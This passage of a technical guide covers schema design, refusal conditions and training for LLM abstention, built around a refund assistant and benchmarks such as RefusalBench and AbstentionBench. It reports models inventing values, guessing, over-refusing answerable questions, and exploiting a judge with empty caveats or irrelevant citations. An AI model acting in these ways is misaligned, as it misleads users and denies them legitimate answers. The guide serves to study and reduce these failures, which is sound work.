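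Reasoning before answering, which helps with accuracy, made Qwen3.5-9B more likely to pad its lists. When given a minimum length, the model padded 81% to 83% of lists with reasoning on, compared with 43% to 47% with reasoning off. In nearly nine out of ten of the padded cases, its reasoning had mentioned the shortage.

Retrying made overlong lists much more common. When a reply breaks the schema, software libraries often send it back with the error message. Barali and Paudel did this once for every list that fell short of the stated minimum. For Qwen3.5-9B, 10.0% of these lists had too many entries before the retry and 69.0% did afterwards. For Kimi K3, one of six larger models they tested for comparison, the share rose from 14.0% to 78.3%. The error message repeats the minimum, so a model that had correctly stopped early receives an instruction to continue. Nobody has tested whether adding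 "fewer is fine" to the message would prevent this.

Barali and Paudel tested no closed models, which may invent fewer entries to meet a minimum. GPT-5.5 invented entries in only 3 of Usman's 20 lists with a minimum. High minimums are also rare in practice. Among 9,542 published schemas, 7.7% required at least one entry in some list of texts or records, and 0.3% required two or more. But even a minimum of one led to more invented entries. On documents with nothing to list, 34.9% of outputs had at least one entry when no count was given, compared with 42.3% when a minimum was stated and 82.4% when it was enforced.

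### How benchmarks score missing values

A retailer choosing a model for this kind of work will probably look at benchmarks for extracting data from documents. How a benchmark treats blanks determines whether a high score is evidence that the model rarely invents content.

*SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models turn images into JSON. If a model can't find the value of a required field and the schema doesn't specify a default, the researchers instruct it to use the first value of a closed list, 0 for a number, "false" for a yes-or-no field and 1 January 1970 for a date. If a list has a minimum length, the model should fill it with such placeholders. The researchers built the answer key with the same rules, so a model gets credit for following them.

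This makes scoring repeatable, and a program can recognise a date in 1970 as a placeholder, but not 0 or "false". In the refund record, the first value is "approve" for the decision field and "unopened" for the condition field, so under these rules a model that couldn't read the customer's case at all would approve the refund.

Two unrelated benchmarks, both called *ExtractBench*, treat blanks more sensibly. The one by Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) distinguishes a field with a value, a field with null and a field that is absent from the output. Supplying a value when the document has none is an invention, and leaving out a field when the document has a value for it is an omission. Ferguson and colleagues separate the two because an invention puts false information into the next system, while an omission loses true information.

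The other benchmark, from the document-processing company LlamaIndex, requires models to use null for anything a document doesn't contain. In *ExtractBench*, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) report that models typically fail on crowded forms by inventing values for blank fields. Suppose a form has ten fields and four are blank. A model that reads the six values correctly and returns null for the rest scores 10 out of 10, while one that reads the same six but invents the other four scores 6. A benchmark that only counted how many of the six real values each model found would rate them equally. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their measures mainly count values found, so surplus fields lower a model's score only slightly.

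Even the LlamaIndex scoring can reward a guess, because it penalizes a wrong value and a needless null equally. The best choice is therefore whichever is more likely to be right. If a smudged field has a 30% chance of containing the date the model would guess and a 20% chance of being blank, the guess has the higher expected score. A payment program needs a larger penalty for a wrong date than for a needless null, because a wrong date can release money, while a null only sends the case to staff.

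The answer keys can be unreliable. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) reports major errors in every structured-output dataset its researchers examined. People are also poor at catching errors that the scores miss, because invented values in JSON look structurally correct, as *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) notes in its comparison of 21 models.

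### The refund record, field by field

The refund record so far has only one escape value, the decision "refer", which isn't enough because the model fills in the source and the deadline before the decision. In a case the policy doesn't cover, the model would have to invent a deadline before it could choose "refer", and once that date is in the record, it may not choose "refer".

A better schema gives each field its own way of being empty. The table shows the record for the headphones and for a gift that the policy doesn't cover:

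| Field | Permitted values | Headphones, 25 October | Gift without a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| source | list of policy quotations with section numbers, no minimum | "within 21 days of delivery", section 4 | empty list |
| condition | unopened, opened, damaged, not_stated | not_stated | not_stated |
| deadline | date or null | 22 October | null |
| decision | approve, deny, refer | deny | refer |
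| amount | number or null | 0 | null |

The source list can be empty, even though every approval or denial needs a quotation. If the schema required one, the model would probably find some sentence to put there. The shop's program can enforce the rule afterwards by sending any record with an empty source list to staff.

The shop should keep the condition field only if opened boxes get a smaller refund. In the headphones case, the missing condition doesn't matter because the return is late. If the return had been on time, the program would have to hold the refund until someone asked whether the box had been opened.

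The amount field needs to allow null for undecided cases because 0 is the correct amount for a denied refund. If an undecided case were also recorded as 0, anyone who read only that field would think the refund had been denied.

All five fields are required, even those that accept null. If the model could leave a field out, the shop couldn't tell whether the information was missing or the model had skipped the field.

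A sixth field in which the model rates its evidence may be unreliable. Shan, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *EviBench*, using 3,182 questions about products in online shopping broadcasts. Models chose an answer, gave its sources and classified the evidence as complete, incomplete but sufficient, insufficient or conflicting. The model with the most correct answers (86.83%) classified the evidence correctly only 38.50% of the time.

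That figure overstates the problem. More than half of the questions had incomplete but sufficient evidence, and mistaking it for complete evidence does no harm. A model that made only this mistake would have scored 46%. Still, the result suggests that a form shouldn't require distinctions that nobody will act on. The refund program can get what it needs from the record, since an empty source means the model found no rule, and two contradictory quotations mean there is a conflict.

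The prompt has to explain the new values:

> An empty field is a correct answer when the information is missing. If the customer does not describe the condition of the goods, write "not_stated". Do not work it out from the price, the product or the reason for the return. If no policy sentence covers the case, leave the source list empty, set the deadline and amount to null, and set the decision to "refer".

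The shop's program then checks that the fields agree. An approval or denial must have a quotation, a deadline and an amount, and a referral must have a null amount. If a check fails, the program sends the case to staff. It shouldn't return the record to the model with a message such as "deadline is required", because that would recreate Barali and Paudel's retry loop.

Before launch, a small program can inspect the schema itself. Usman proposes one that flags every required closed list without an escape value. That check would have caught the form on which GPT-5.5 invented a reaction every time. It would also flag the condition field in its first version. But it would pass the old four-field record, whose only closed list already included "refer", and miss the deadline and the amount. The shop's version should therefore go through every required field and flag:

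- a closed list or yes-or-no field with no value for missing information
- a number, date or text field that doesn't accept null
- a list with a minimum length of one or more

The program needs a list of escape values, since it may not otherwise distinguish "refer" from "other". "Other" is a poor substitute for "not_stated" because it means the customer described a condition that isn't on the list.

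A schema that passes this inspection may still fail if the model never uses the escape values. The shop can test this with requests its staff have already settled, running each one as it is and again with one fact removed, such as the condition of the box or the policy sentence on the return period. The model should fill in the corresponding field when the fact is there and leave it empty when the fact is gone. If it writes "unopened" both times, the shop needs a different model for that field or should ask the customer on the returns page.

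## Writing refusal conditions and measuring their cost

The refund record can now show that a fact is missing, and the assistant can refer a case to staff. The assistant's prompt covers only some of the situations that call for a referral.

The retailer could try one general rule, such as "If you do not know the answer, say 'I don't know'". When Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave this line to twelve versions of four small open models, the average share of factual questions that they declined rose from 4% to 55%. The line clearly has an effect, but a reviewer can't test whether the model followed it, because nobody can look up whether a model knows an answer the way they can look up whether the policy has a rule on gifts.

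### Six kinds of flawed evidence

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, distinguish six reasons why a question may have no reliable answer. Each can become a condition that a reviewer can check:

| Problem | Example at the refund desk | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact, which the customer knows | The return is in time, but the customer doesn't mention whether the box was opened | Ask |
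| Missing fact, which the customer can't supply | The policy has no rule on gifts | Hand over to staff |
| Contradictory sources | Two clauses of the current policy give different return periods | Hand over and name both |
| Ambiguous question | A customer who bought two pairs on different dates wants to return "the headphones" | Ask which pair |
| False premise | A customer asks how to claim 86 dollars under "your 45-day policy" | Correct the premise and decide |
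| Wrong level of detail | A customer asks at what hour the return period ends, but the policy gives only the day | Answer in part, with the date |
| Matter of opinion | A customer asks whether 21 days is fair | Decide the refund and decline the rest |

In RefusalBench, a model should decline whenever one of these problems is serious. A refund desk doesn't always have to, because it can ask the customer for some facts and the policy often settles the case even if the question is flawed. For example, the customer who cites a 45-day policy needs to be told the right deadline. The table omits disagreements between the policy and the help page because the source ranking already resolves them.

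The assistant should ask only if the reply could change the decision. If both pairs of headphones are past their deadlines, it doesn't matter which pair the customer means.

The record needs two more values for the decision field, "ask_item" and "ask_condition". The shop's program can then send a question with fixed wording, and pass the case to staff if the customer's reply doesn't settle it. The prompt could read:

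> Choose "ask_item" if the request could refer to more than one item and the decision would differ between them. Choose "ask_condition" if the return is in time and the customer has not described the item's condition. Choose "refer" if no policy sentence covers the case, if two policy sentences or two order entries disagree on something that affects the decision, or if the customer disputes the order record. Otherwise choose "approve" or "deny", even if the customer misquotes the policy, wants more detail than it gives or asks for an opinion.

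### Why models guess, and a scoring rule that discourages it

Even with clear refusal conditions, the prompt has to overcome a habit of guessing that ordinary grading encourages. Most tests, according to Kalai and colleagues, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than admitting ignorance earns. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to keep the ones that guess.

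*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and state the penalty in the prompt. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, then:

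Expected score of answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Since 1 − t is positive, answering scores above zero only if the confidence p is greater than the threshold t.

With t = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2.) For a model that is 60% confident:

Expected score of answering = 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and declining scores 0, a model that is 60% confident should decline, because answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Ordinary grading, which doesn't penalize wrong answers, would give the same guess an expected 0.6 points. At 90% confidence, the expected score with the penalty is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so the model should answer.

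A retailer can set the threshold from its own costs. Suppose a correct automatic decision saves 4 dollars of staff time, a wrong one costs 12 dollars, and a referral saves nothing. An error costs three times what a correct decision saves, so the penalty L is 3 and the threshold is t = L/(1 + L) = 0.75. Deciding at 60% confidence would lose the retailer an average of 2.40 dollars per case.

The same rule can take other forms. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t points for a right answer and subtracts t for a wrong one, so an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − t. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 points and a wrong one loses 0.85. The paper cautions that such a rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its own chance of being right.

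### Do models follow a stated threshold?

Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of 2025 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They deducted one point per error, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. They left the scoring out of the prompt in one run and included an equivalent rule in another. They also tried a consistency check, in which the model answered twice, compared its answers and declined to answer if they differed.

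| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Score with penalty, not stated | Score with penalty, stated | Stated, plus consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule raised all four models' scores, and the models declined more often as the threshold rose, but they still answered too often. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher.

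The consistency check also shows how accuracy rankings discourage caution. When the prompt didn't state the scoring, the check reduced errors in all four models but also cut Grok 4's accuracy from 49% to 36%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check.

Other models respond to thresholds but apply them badly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B, without a stated threshold, was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of 38.6%. When the prompt stated a threshold, a one-percentage-point rise in confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the threshold, which left the model somewhat too cautious. Moon reports that, in the same research, GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the threshold was just 10%.

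Moon's small models, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters, hardly followed the threshold at all. Moon stated it with and without an extra line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain". These are the average shares of 500 questions that the twelve versions declined:

| Prompt | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

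Naming the reply "I abstain" increased refusals far more than raising the threshold from 50% to 90%, which had almost no effect. Without the line naming the reply, the models even declined less often at the higher threshold, although following the rule would have made them decline more often. Someone who tested only the 75% threshold might have seen refusals rise from 20% to 91% and concluded that the models had become careful about their confidence.

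Moon got similar results from eight other open models, including two with 32 billion parameters. With the extra line, raising the threshold changed their refusal rates by −0.6 to 4.8 percentage points. Moon also tried telling the twelve small versions how likely their answer was to be right, but the threshold still had little effect. Moon didn't test any closed models, and the four that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold, so stating one may be worth trying with a strong model, but it can't serve as a precise setting.

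Code can apply the threshold instead. In Moon's version, the model answers every question and then, in a fresh prompt, judges whether each answer is correct. A program reads the probability of "true", adjusts it using questions with known answers, and releases the answer only if the adjusted probability exceeds the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the model answered 46% of questions with this method and got 71% of those right. With the "I abstain" line, it answered only 7% and got 82% of those right.

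However, the adjustment must be made on questions similar to those the model will face. When Moon adjusted the probabilities on one set of trivia questions and applied the same adjustment to another, the method did worse at the 75% threshold than declining every question. A retailer would need a few hundred of its own settled cases, and might need new ones whenever its customers' questions changed.

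### Does the retrieved text contain the answer?

A condition such as "no policy sentence covers the case" depends on whether the documents contain enough to decide the case, not on the model's confidence or whether the documents are on the right subject. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) defines a sufficient set of passages as one that contains everything needed for a complete answer, including any intermediate facts. The sentence "within 21 days of delivery" is highly relevant to the headphones case but insufficient without the delivery date.

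Retrieval looks for relevant passages but doesn't detect missing information. The paper argues that whether the passages contain enough to answer the question doesn't depend on the model reading them, so a small separate program might judge this before the main model generates anything. If the passages fall short, the system can search again or refuse. For the refund assistant, part of this judgment is trivial, since code can check whether the order record has a delivery date.

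Supplying documents without a check can make a model refuse less often. *Sufficient Context* (2024) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro's refusals fell from 100% to 18.6% on one set of questions when it received retrieved text, while GPT-4o's fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. The paper suggests that any text may raise a model's confidence. It also reports that models answered correctly more often when the text was sufficient, but usually still gave more wrong answers than refusals.

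An explicit refusal condition works well when the answer is absent from the passages. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested three small models on questions from two collections. Setiawan instructed them to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information, and the required JSON record allowed "abstain" as a decision. When Setiawan removed the passages containing the answer and left only similar-looking ones, the models answered at most 3% of the questions.

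The models did much worse when one passage contained a false answer. For example, Setiawan replaced a singer's name with another and left the rest of the passage unchanged. The models answered 41.6% of the questions on average, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name or fact. Asking the models to first consider whether the passages contained enough information to answer made little difference. This is to be expected, because a false passage can contain all the information needed for an answer.

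Setiawan also compared each answer with the one the model gave without documents, and had the system decline if they conflicted. This cut the share of misleading questions it answered to 13.3%, but also discarded many correct answers. The check would work particularly badly for a shop, because a model that had learned 30-day windows from other retailers would give an answer that conflicted with the shop's correct policy. The system would then decline the very questions for which the document had corrected the model's answer.

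Prompts that combine "use only these documents" with "otherwise say you don't know" are sometimes called guarded prompts. *SLO-Conditioned Action Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nunepalli, 2026) compared them with a plain instruction to answer from the context, using the small model GPT-4.1 nano and 200 questions, some of which had no answer in the documents. A guarded prompt with two retrieved passages had the best score of any fixed setting on a single measure that combined correctness, cost, invented answers and refusals.

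This is weak evidence that guarding reduces invented content. The paper doesn't list separate results for the unguarded prompt, which Nunepalli tried only with five passages. Longer inputs lower the score, so the winning setting may lead partly because its input is shorter. Even with guarding, the small model still got many answers wrong. Given five passages, it refused 28.5% of the questions and answered 30% correctly.

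Nunepalli also trained a program to choose a setting for each question, with the option of refusing. When the score weighted cost heavily, the program refused 95.5% of questions and answered 1.5% correctly. Another version refused everything. Both scored far below the fixed guarded prompt, even on the measure Nunepalli had used to train them. A retailer that rewards its system for low costs and few complaints should therefore also set a minimum share of questions that the system must answer.

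### Recognising the reason to refuse

RefusalBench tests all six kinds of flawed evidence. Muhamed and colleagues started with two sets of 100 questions that leading models could answer, one based on single documents and the other on several. They used language models to damage the question or the evidence in 176 ways, for example by removing a company's chief executive from a passage or by giving two figures for its revenue. The question was still answerable after slight damage, but after moderate or severe damage the model was supposed to decline and give the correct reason out of six. An expert who checked 180 items from each set approved 93.1% of the single-document items and 88.3% of the multi-document items.

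The researchers tested more than 30 models. On single documents, Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest refusal accuracy at 73.0%. On several documents, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest at 47.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 36.1%. These scores are lower than the share of bad questions that the models declined, because a refusal with the wrong reason counts as a failure.

A team that measured only missed refusals would have rated GPT-4o among the safest models. On single documents, it missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it gave the right reason just 54.1% of the time. It also refused more than 60% of the answerable questions. Those questions contained slight defects, so GPT-4o would probably refuse fewer questions without defects.

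Models that missed fewer refusals usually had more false refusals, with a correlation of −0.78 between the two error rates on single documents. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens to think improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their exact rates are a poor guide to how current models perform.

When models gave the wrong reason, they tended to choose "missing information". They almost never detected that a question asked for the wrong level of detail. At the refund desk, a wrong reason does harm only if it changes the response. If the assistant treats an ambiguous request as a missing policy rule, staff receive a case that one question to the customer would have settled. If it treats a false premise as missing information, the customer waits for staff to confirm a deadline that is already in the policy. The decision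 field should therefore have one value for each response, rather than one for each of the six reasons.

Self-rated confidence cannot replace these refusal conditions. When Muhamed and colleagues asked models how confident they were, more than 73% of the replies gave the maximum rating, although only 40% to 69% were correct.

### Counting what a refusal rule costs

An example with made-up numbers shows how to measure the effect of a rule. A shop tests its assistant on 1,000 questions, of which the policy and the order record settle 800. The other 200 have no answer in those sources. Without a refusal rule, the assistant answers all 800 answerable questions and invents content in 60 of those answers. It also invents answers to 150 of the unanswerable questions and declines the other 50 unprompted. The shop then adds a rule and repeats the test:

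| Result | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, correct answer | 740 | 666 |
| Answerable, invented content | 60 | 54 |
| Answerable, refused | 0 | 80 |
| Unanswerable, invented content | 150 | 40 |
| Unanswerable, refused | 50 | 160 |

Four rates summarise the table:

Coverage = answers / all questions = 950 / 1,000 = 95% without the rule, and 760 / 1,000 = 76% with it

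Missed refusals = unanswerable questions answered / all unanswerable questions = 150 / 200 = 75%, and 40 / 200 = 20%

False refusals = answerable questions refused / all answerable questions = 0 / 800 = 0%, and 80 / 800 = 10%

Inventions per answer = (60 + 150) / 950 = 22.1%, and (54 + 40) / 760 = 12.4%

The rule prevents 116 inventions, 110 of which would have been answers to unanswerable questions. When the assistant answers an answerable question, it is wrong just as often as before, since 60 / 800 and 54 / 720 are both 7.5%. The rule made it skip a tenth of these questions, but the skipped answers were wrong no more often than the rest. The drop from 22.1% to 12.4% therefore doesn't show that the assistant became better at reading the policy. The remaining 54 errors occur where the evidence is sufficient, so a stricter refusal rule is not the way to reduce them. The source ranking and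 the check of the quoted sentence are more likely to help.

In exchange, the shop loses 74 correct answers. The other six of the 80 false refusals replaced answers that would have been wrong anyway. Whether this is a good trade depends on what an error costs. With a penalty of L points per invention, the scores are:

Without the rule = 740 − 210 × L

With the rule = 666 − 94 × L

The two scores are equal when L = 74 / 116, or about 0.64. At the earlier example's penalty of 3, the rule raises the score from 110 to 384. It would lower the score only if an invented answer did less than about two thirds as much harm as a correct answer did good, which might be true for a tool that suggests gift ideas.

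The result also depends heavily on how many questions are unanswerable. If only 20 of the 1,000 were unanswerable and all the rates stayed the same, the rule would prevent about 18 invented answers and lose about 91 correct ones. It would be worth using only if an invented answer did at least five times as much harm as a correct answer does good. A test set in which a fifth or more of the questions are unanswerable can therefore make a rule look excellent even if it would do more harm than good on a desk where nearly every request is answerable. The shop should estimate the real share from its own records before choosing how strict to be.

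With GPT-4o's rates from RefusalBench, the model in the original example would answer only about nine of the 200 unanswerable questions, but it would refuse more than 480 of the 800 answerable ones. Coverage would fall to about a third, and the retailer's staff would have to handle the rest.

In live use, false refusals are easier to count than missed refusals, because every referral reaches a staff member who can record whether the policy settled the case. A missed refusal looks like any other approval or denial, so the shop has to have someone check a random sample of those against the policy. It should count needless questions to customers separately, because they only delay the answer briefly, while a false refusal prevents the model from giving one.

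The shop's test of the escape values removes one fact from each settled case. Before launch, the shop can use the method of RefusalBench to extend this test with four more copies of each case. The first has a harmless flaw, such as a misspelt product name, and the assistant should still decide it. The assistant should return "refer" for the second, which has an added contradictory clause, and "ask_item" for the third, which has a second pair of headphones in the order. In the fourth, the customer cites a 45-day window, and the assistant should keep the original decision. If the assistant refers all of the last three, it is detecting that something is wrong without identifying the problem.

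## Training models to respect the limits

How readily a model declines when prompted to do so depends largely on its training. Usman gives this as the reason the three Claude models reacted differently to the same form. A retailer that rents a commercial model relies on the developer's training, while one that runs an open model can train it further.

Developers can show the model examples of refusals, penalise unsupported claims more than refusals, reward it for obeying the highest-ranking instruction, or reward it for output that fits a schema. Each method can also teach something the developer didn't intend.

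### Examples of refusals

In refusal tuning, the developer collects questions that the model gets wrong, pairs them with replies such as "I don't know", and trains the model to make those replies more likely. The training set also includes questions the model gets right, with their answers unchanged, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything. The examples don't include reasons for answering or refusing, so the model has to learn some feature that separates the two groups, and it may learn a poor one, such as whether a name is unfamiliar.

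*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works for two kinds of invention. In an unassociated invention, the answer has little to do with the subject. For example, a model with no information about Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". A model that gives Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago makes an associated invention. The answer is wrong, but Obama and Chicago often appear together in training text.

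The researchers had Llama-3-8B complete 12,293 such sentences. They sorted the wrong answers by blocking the model's access to the person's name at the point where it predicts the next word. If this changed the probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, they classed the wrong answer as associated.

They then trained one copy of the model to refuse unassociated inventions and another to refuse associated ones. They used 1,000 inventions paired with refusals and 1,000 correct answers to train each copy. On new questions, the first copy refused 82% of unassociated inventions but only 28% of associated ones. The second refused 33% of associated inventions and 23.5% of unassociated ones.

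The first copy also refused 29.5% of the questions that the model had originally answered correctly. It was therefore no more likely to refuse an associated invention than a correct answer. The table estimates the overall effect by applying the first copy's refusal rates, which come from 200 test questions of each type, to all 12,293 sentences:

| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
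| Correct answers | 3,506 | 2,472 |
| Associated inventions | 1,406 | 1,012 |
| Unassociated inventions | 7,381 | 1,329 |
| Inventions per answer | 71.5% | 48.6% |

On this estimate, coverage falls to 39%, and associated inventions make up 43% of all errors, up from 16%. Training removes most of the errors, but the remaining ones are harder to spot.

### What happens inside the model

A model processes text through a series of layers that each update its internal state, a long list of numbers for every token. When Llama-3-8B recalls a fact correctly, its early layers assemble what it has learned about the person, its middle layers carry this information to the end of the sentence, and its upper layers select the answer. Cheang and colleagues found that the model produces associated inventions by the same process. The internal states behind unassociated inventions contain much less information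 about the person, so they cluster together. Refusal tuning can train the model to refuse when its state falls in that cluster, but the states behind associated inventions are scattered among those behind correct answers.

Detectors have the same difficulty. The best one that Cheang and colleagues trained on Llama's internal states scored 0.93 for unassociated inventions and 0.69 for associated ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Using the probability of the answer token as the detector scored 0.86 and 0.49, so a confidence threshold would miss associated inventions too. Associated inventions were more common for well-known subjects, making up 14% of completions about the most popular subjects and 1% about the least popular.

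The refund assistant's 30-day window resembles an associated invention, since many shops do allow 30 days. The experiment tested two small models on facts recalled from memory, so it doesn't directly measure what happens when the policy is in the prompt. But it gives a retailer little reason to expect refusal tuning to remove the 30-day error. Cheang and colleagues recommend external fact-checking for such errors, and at the refund desk, the comparison with the policy provides that check.

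Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied questions that have no known answer or whose answer is missing from the supplied text. They measured the model's leaning just before it writes its first word:

Margin = score of the likeliest token that starts an answer − score of the likeliest token that starts a refusal

The margin is the answer token's score minus the refusal token's score, where the scores are the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities. A positive margin means that the answer token is more probable than the refusal token. Qwen 3.5 4B, for example, had a margin of 3.25 on one unanswerable question, which made the answer token about 26 times as probable (e^3.25 ≈ 26). Across ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or refused in 97.6% of cases.

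The margin was positive for 27% of unanswerable questions on average, but it tended to be lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the models had some internal signal that the answer was missing. The researchers traced the decision to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the model. Components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour refusing act mostly near the end, often too weakly to reverse the model's tendency to answer.

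Strengthening the refusal components up to threefold made the models answer fewer unanswerable questions (19.7%, down from 29.6%) but refuse more answerable ones (41.5%, up from 32.0%). A small classifier that took each component's contribution as a separate input cut false refusals to 12.7%. It chose correctly between answering and refusing 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin alone. A retailer needs access to the model's internal states to use such a classifier.

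The two accounts are compatible because they cover different errors. Nguyen and colleagues leave out wrong answers to answerable questions, which are the errors Cheang and colleagues studied. If the policy has no rule on gifts, the model probably has a signal that training can strengthen, but it may have no signal that anything is wrong if it remembers 30 days from other shops.

### Rewards for right answers and for declining

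Developers also train models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question several times and a program scores each attempt. A common version makes attempts that score above the average for that question more likely and those that score below it less likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question, of which two are right, five are wrong and one is "I don't know". The table compares a reward for correctness alone with one that also deducts three points for a wrong answer:

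| Attempt | Correctness only: reward | Compared with average | Three-point penalty: reward | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | +0.75 | 1 | +2.625 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +1.625 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −0.25 | −3 | −1.375 |

Training discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong answer under the first reward, but encourages it on this question under the second. On an easier question with six right answers, one wrong answer and one "I don't know", the average under the second reward would be 0.375, so training would discourage saying "I don't know". The penalty can therefore teach a model to decline selectively if the training questions vary in difficulty and the scoring is accurate.

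Reasoning training has mostly used problems that have a correct answer and rewarded models for finding it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects refusals. The benchmark contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One asks how much medicine to give a dog prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The researchers also took maths and science problems and removed everything before the final question.

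One study compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average, even on maths and science. The models often made up missing information and gave a definite answer, even when they had expressed doubt in their written reasoning. Letting them reason for longer improved accuracy but generally lowered abstention further.

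The comparison covers only two pairs of models, both now well out of date, but a second test also suggests that the reward causes at least part of the drop in abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues tested copies of Tülu 3, an open model, that its developers had published after each stage of training. The last stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, lowered abstention. A carefully written system prompt raised abstention in the models they tested, so developers can recover some of the loss without retraining.

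Later work confirms the weakness but suggests that developers can correct it. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared six reasoning models with their ordinary versions and found a larger gap between answering and abstaining in the reasoning models. The reasoning models also wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones. Rewarding shorter reasoning improved abstention. This makes sense if the models use the extra reasoning to invent the missing facts, but a reward for brevity could also teach a model to stop too early on hard questions that have answers.

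*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have an internal signal that a problem is unsolvable, but their answers don't reflect it. Nguyen and colleagues found something similar in ordinary models. If so, correcting the behaviour might take little training. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that ten steps of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, restored abstention in a reasoning model. According to its subtitle, one example is enough. A detector of missing premises built before this training still worked afterwards, which suggests that the training left the signal intact and changed how the model acted on it.

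If so little training can restore abstention, a retailer that trains its model for another purpose, such as a friendlier tone, might accidentally make it abstain less. The retailer should repeat its tests with missing facts after any further training.

If a model is rewarded for declining and too many training questions are unanswerable, it may learn to refuse in general, as Nunepalli's program did. If a second model does the scoring, the model being trained will also learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. The judge in AbstentionBench matched human labels 88% of the time and counted caveats as abstention. That is accurate enough to compare models, but a model trained against such a judge could learn to add "this may vary" to an invented deadline. Similarly, if a model is rewarded for supported claims and the judge accepts any citation, the model can get the reward by attaching irrelevant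 ones.

### Training for rank and for format

Developers train a model to rank instructions by using conversations in which the parties disagree and rewarding replies that follow the party with more authority. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) includes a test with this kind of conversation. A developer tells the model to reply with a single haiku no matter what, the user asks for three, and the model passes only if it replies with exactly one.

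Guo and Wolfe tested how well models follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, which contains the chain of command. They used 596 prompts to cover 225 clauses. GPT-4o complied with the Spec on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Compliance with the chain of command was among the areas that improved. Reasoning models generally complied more often than faster models released around the same time, so reasoning training, which can make models less likely to abstain, doesn't seem to make them less likely to follow written rules.

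These figures can't isolate the effect of training on ranked instructions, because the models differ in many other ways. Guo and Wolfe point out that older models were also tested on rules written after their training. GPT-5 Thinking was both the grader and the highest-scoring model, so some bias in its favour is possible. The test has fewer than three everyday prompts per clause, so it provides little evidence of how reliably a model follows any one rule.

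Training on ranked instructions could also teach a model to judge facts by who supplied them, and so to dismiss a customer who rightly says that the parcel never arrived. The returns policy is a harder case because it arrives as a tool output, and models learn to ignore commands in tool outputs because an attacker may have planted them. Policies contain many commands, such as "Do not refund opened software", and a model that applies this training too broadly might disregard them. The shop can reduce the risk by stating in the system prompt that the assistant must apply the rules in the policy, and by testing whether it follows policy sentences worded as commands.

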